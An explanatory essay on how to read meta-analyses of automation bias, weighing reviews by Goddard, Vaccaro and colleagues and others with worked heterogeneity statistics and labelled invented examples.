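*Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) included 74 papers, mostly from health care and aviation, out of 13,821 retrieved. It estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), shows that this figure comes from only four of the 74 studies. Three of them, Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009), tested doctors reading electrocardiograms. The fourth, Sowan (2006), tested how well nurses spotted errors in orders for drug infusions.

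| Study | Wrong decisions with wrong advice | Wrong decisions in the control group | Difference | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 17.1 points | 43% |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 8.3 points | 34% |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 12.5 points | 13% |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 14.7 points | 10% |

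Wrong decisions rose from 42 to 54 per cent across the four studies, so the 26 per cent increase is relative and the absolute increase is about 12 percentage points. The estimate mainly reflects results for electrocardiograms, which carry 87 per cent of the weight. Sowan's control group had handwritten orders, which is a different comparison from working without an aid. Goddard's search ended in January 2010, so the estimate does not cover modern AI.

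In four other studies, none with a control group, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. The choice of denominator matters here too. In Westbrook's study (2005), only 29 per cent of first answers were right, so clinicians who switched from right to wrong in 7 per cent of cases lost about a quarter of their correct answers. Overall accuracy still rose to 50 per cent. Goddard also found that clinical studies rarely reported how often the aid was right, so she could not examine how the effect changes with the aid's reliability.

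Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis, when it was hard to check whether the aid was right. They linked the bias to mental load, which a difficult diagnosis can impose by itself, whereas the monitoring experiments had suggested that people miss failures because they are busy with something else. But few of the studies they reviewed had tested the bias statistically against a control condition, and the studies reported it in very different ways.

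Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of newer systems. The studies were published between January 2015 and April 2025 and had 19,774 participants in total. They most often measured agreement with wrong recommendations, but some counted how often participants changed their answers and others used the weight of advice, so averaging the results would mix different quantities. Romeo and Conti also treated complacency and automation bias as the same thing, and they left out conference papers, where much research on human–computer interaction appears.

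Summarising studies one at a time can also repeat their weaknesses. Romeo and Conti, for example, present the accuracy gaps in Dratsch's mammogram experiment as drops caused by wrong AI predictions, although that experiment had no unaided condition.

### Why team performance is a different quantity

The largest of these meta-analyses, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. To combine results scored on different scales, the meta-analysis used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores.

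| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Whichever was better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
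| Whichever was better alone, in creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The size of the effect varied significantly with the type of task and the relative skill of the person and the AI, but not with the type of participant or whether people were given explanations or information about the AI's confidence.

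Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the role of relative skill with experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time on their own and 90 per cent with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at choosing when to trust the AI.

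Someone who copied every answer from the AI would score exactly as well as the AI. When the AI alone outperforms the person alone, a pair can therefore score below the AI only if the person overrules correct advice more often than she corrects wrong advice. The −0.54 suggests that, in those experiments, algorithm aversion lowered scores more than automation bias did, so the −0.23 is not good evidence of over-reliance.

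Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. One person copies it every time, so he gets 80 right and makes 20 commission errors. Another person corrects eight of the AI's 20 errors but wrongly overrules 12 of its 80 correct answers, so she gets 76 right. She follows wrong advice less often, but her result would look worse in this meta-analysis.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis to see whether participants had been able to learn. The typical study lasted one session, had about 30 cases and gave participants no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback. The average g against the better of person and AI was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap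 was wider when the AI also explained its advice, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

Feedback may well help people judge when to believe an explanation. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways, and only 24 effects came from studies with both feedback and explanations. In the three studies for which Berger, Burton and colleagues had case-by-case data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals. This would raise the human-AI pair's score, but it might also lead people to follow more of the AI's errors.

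### Counting studies on each side

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report that nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a lack of incentive to check the AI may explain much of the automation bias in earlier studies.

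The count of nine is uncertain. Ziadeh and Knoche list one study twice, and the groups of positive studies they go on to describe add up to ten. Their introduction also cites one of the nine as having found little or no evidence of automation bias. That may be a reasonable description of a study with mixed results, but it shows that the count depends on how reviewers classify such studies.

Even a perfect count of positive studies could mislead, because whether a result is statistically significant depends on the study's size as well as on the effect. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy from 75 to 63 per cent in every one of 13 trials, and each trial compares about 175 independent decisions with wrong advice and 175 without. On average, nine of the 13 trials would show a statistically significant loss. With only 50 decisions in each group, about three would. The true effect is the same in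 every trial, so the disagreement within each set of 13 would be due to chance, and a reviewer who attributed it to differences between the trials would be wrong.

### Measuring how much trials disagree

A meta-analysis avoids this problem by using the size and precision of each result. Let yᵢ be the effect in study i, such as the change in accuracy on wrong-advice cases compared with the unaided baseline, and let vᵢ be the square of its standard error. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the result. Each study gets a weight wᵢ = 1/vᵢ, ȳ is the weighted average of the effects, and k is the number of studies.

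Q = Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Q adds up how far the studies' results lie from their average, relative to each study's margin of error. If all the studies had the same true effect, Q would be about k − 1, where k is the number of studies. A larger value suggests heterogeneity.

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q

I² is the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. Researchers set it to zero if the formula gives a negative number, and do the same for τ², an estimate of the variance of the true effects:

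τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σwᵢ − (Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ)]

The square root of the between-study variance, τ, is usually easier to interpret than the variance because it is in the same units as the effect. If τ is 10 percentage points, the true effects in different settings typically lie about 10 points from their average.

The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting is expected to lie:

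prediction interval = μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ is the average effect, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier. The multiplier usually comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies.

Suppose a review finds 12 equally precise trials in which wrong advice lowers accuracy by 12 points on average, with a standard error of 3 points and a τ of 10 points. Each trial must then have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Q is about 149, compared with the 11 we would expect if all the true effects were equal, and I² is 93 per cent.

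| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average | −12 ± 1.96 × 3 | about −18 to −6 points |
| 95% prediction interval for a new setting | −12 ± 2.23 × √(100 + 9) | about −35 to +11 points |

The confidence interval shows that wrong advice does harm on average, but the prediction interval is wide enough that the harm in the next setting could be three times the average or absent. More trials of the same kind would not narrow the prediction interval much. With 48 trials and a standard error of 1.5, the confidence interval would narrow to between −15 and −9 points, but the prediction interval would still run from about −32 to +8.

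I² alone can't show how far apart the effects are. If the true effects typically differed by only one point, and every trial was large enough to have a standard error of 0.3, I² would still be 92 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 97.7 per cent for their comparison with the better of person and AI, but that figure doesn't show whether the differences are large enough to matter in practice.

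A rough calculation from the published standard error, assuming the 106 experiments counted about equally, suggests that their true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The prediction interval would then run from around −1.8 to +1.4, or from a very large loss to a very large gain. The moderators the researchers tested explained some of the heterogeneity, but much of it remained.

By contrast, Goddard's four studies showed no detectable heterogeneity, with a Q of 1.51 and an I² of zero. With so few studies, this is weak evidence that the effects agree, since a standard approximation puts the upper limit of I² at about 85 per cent. Even if τ were zero, the prediction interval for the relative risk would run from about 0.95 to 1.66, or from slightly fewer wrong decisions to two-thirds more.

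### What a hospital or an army could conclude

If the 12 invented trials tested clinicians, a hospital about to buy similar software could not assume that its own staff would lose 12 points when the software was wrong. On these figures, they would have about a one in seven chance of losing nothing and nearly a one in four chance of losing more than 20 points. They could also gain points, since Goddard notes that some studies found better performance even when the advice was inappropriate, perhaps because the advice made people look again.

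The hospital would learn more from testing its own staff. Suppose it ran a trial with roughly 150 decisions on wrong-advice cases in each group and found a loss of 2 points, with a standard error of 5. Combining this result with the 12 trials would give an estimated loss of about 4 points, with a range from a 13-point loss to a 5-point gain. The local result would get about four times the weight of the average from the 12 trials, because results differ so widely across the other settings.

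The hospital would also need to know how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, even a 35-point loss in accuracy on those cases adds fewer than two errors per 100 patients, and better decisions on the other 95 could outweigh them.

An army might judge the same figures differently if each extra error could kill civilians. It would have reason to plan for the bad end of the interval, for example by requiring independent confirmation of each target. But it should not apply an interval from clinical trials to a targeting system, because the interval covers only settings that resemble those in the review. If no trial tested soldiers under fire, the formula can't make up for the missing evidence.

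### What the review would have to establish

The review needs one defined outcome. For automation bias, the most useful is how far accuracy falls below the unaided baseline when the advice is wrong. Omission and commission errors need separate results, because a single accuracy score could hide differences between studies. Goddard found four studies of computer-aided detection in which inaccurate output made readers worse both at finding targets and at recognizing images without one. In four others, readers found more targets but also wrongly flagged more images that had none.

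The apparent size of an effect also depends on the scale used to measure it. In Bernstein's experiment, wrong verdicts from the aid made radiologists about eight to twelve times as likely to miss a cancer, but only about 1.6 times as likely to order an unnecessary follow-up. In percentage points, the effect on follow-ups was at least as large, because unnecessary follow-ups were already common without the aid. Reviewers who chose the scale after seeing the results could make either error look like the main problem.

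They must also allow for repeated answers by the same person. If each person gives m answers, the effective number of decisions in a group is:

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If 30 people make six decisions each and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, their 180 decisions carry only as much information as 90 independent ones. Trials in which the same people work with and without the aid need a different correction, because comparing each person with themselves cancels out some of the differences in skill.

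Goddard's pooled estimate seems to have counted repeated decisions by the same person as independent. Tsai had 30 physicians, but the analysis lists 180 in each group. Southern had 56 residents with wrong advice and 49 without, and the analysis lists twice as many. Her margin of error may therefore be too narrow. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model that groups related effects, but they acknowledge that their weights don't account for how many cases each study used. Some studies had 500 images and others only 15, so a few unusual images in a small study could have had a large influence.

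The reviewers should name their moderators before they see the results. If they test ten features that have no effect, each at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. Vaccaro and colleagues registered their review in advance. Berger, Burton and colleagues had a good theoretical reason to examine feedback, but the results they analysed were already public when they chose it, so their finding needs to be tested on new data.

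A systematic review should treat comparisons within a study separately from comparisons between studies. Lyell and Coiera linked automation bias to demanding tasks by looking across the literature. But when Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues varied task complexity within one experiment (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017), they detected no effect on the bias. The two results could both be right if complex prescriptions are not harder to check. The experiment is still better evidence about complexity, since studies of hard and easy tasks usually also differ in their participants, software and measures.

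Finally, the review must check for selective publication. With 50 decisions in each group, a trial needs a measured loss of about 18 points to reach statistical significance. If the true loss is 12 points and journals publish only significant results, every published trial of this size will exaggerate the loss. Researchers often look for selective publication with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision. A shortage of small studies with small effects suggests some are missing.

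Goddard had too few studies to use a funnel plot. Even in a larger review, a funnel plot could mislead, because small trials often test professionals in realistic simulators while large ones test online workers, and the true effects may differ between the two kinds of trial. Comparing trial registries with published papers would help reveal unpublished trials.

Published papers also leave out some results. Goddard found that researchers often had the data to measure automation bias but rarely did so, because they were studying something else. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, and argued that any bias would favour studies in which people and AI did well together. Their reasoning doesn't apply to automation bias, where a large loss is the more striking result.

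### When expertise and task change together

The studies in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey show how two moderators can become impossible to separate. The table uses the groups described in the survey, so it has ten positive studies instead of nine.

| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, task they had no knowledge of | 5 | 0 |
| Experts, task unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
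| Experts, task like their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |
| Online workers, task they knew well | 0 | 0 |

Experts doing their usual work showed less automation bias than online workers doing an unfamiliar task. But these groups differ in skill, motivation and task, and any of these could explain the result. The two studies of experts on unfamiliar tasks suggest that the task matters, but two studies are too few to be sure. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, for example whether an offender would commit another crime, which may be harder than describing the present.

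Suppose wrong advice lowers online workers' scores by 20 points on unfamiliar tasks and experts' scores by 5 points on familiar ones. On an unfamiliar task, experts would lose 5 points if expertise explains the whole difference, but 20 if familiarity does. A hospital that wants experienced radiologists to use AI on a new type of scan needs to know which explanation is true. Adjusting the study averages statistically can't settle this, because both explanations fit them perfectly.

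Pooling individual data would help because people also differ within trials. With a record of each decision, reviewers could compare more and less skilled participants who judged the same cases with the same aid, then combine these comparisons across trials. If each of 12 trials measured the difference between these groups with a standard error of 12 points, the pooled standard error would be about 3.5 points. The reviewers could also calculate the same outcome for every trial and check whether people relied on the aid more as the session went on.

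Berger, Burton and colleagues call for researchers to share such data and note that few public datasets exist. Researchers who share their data may not be typical, so reviewers would need to check whether their published results differ from everyone else's. Even complete data could not fill an empty row in the table. That would take a trial that gives both experts and novices familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

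### Results that would decide the question

If the bias were general, people given wrong advice would perform worse than the unaided baseline in nearly every setting. In the invented case, if τ were 4 instead of 10, the prediction interval would run from about −23 to −1 points. A new hospital could then expect wrong advice to do at least some harm, but could not predict exactly how much. To show that the bias was specific to automation, the trials would also need to find a smaller loss when people believed the same wrong advice came from a person.

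If the bias is conditional, moderators named in advance should explain much of the heterogeneity. Suppose wrong advice lowered performance by 20 points in the six trials where it was hard to check and by 4 points in the six where it was easy. That difference would account for about 64 of the τ² of 100, and τ within each group would fall from 10 to about 6. Trials that randomized the ease of checking would also have to show a similar difference, because the pattern across trials might otherwise reflect something else that the hard-to-check trials had in common.

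An effect that was an artefact of measurement would disappear when reviewers calculated every result in the same way. Suppose trials without an unaided group reported gaps of 40 points between right-advice and wrong-advice cases, but people in trials with an unaided group did no worse on wrong-advice cases than they would have done alone. The gaps would then reflect the benefit of right advice. The loss from wrong advice would also look like an artefact if it appeared only in small published trials and not in large registered ones. An average close to zero would not be enough to show an artefact, because large losses in some settings could cancel out gains in others.
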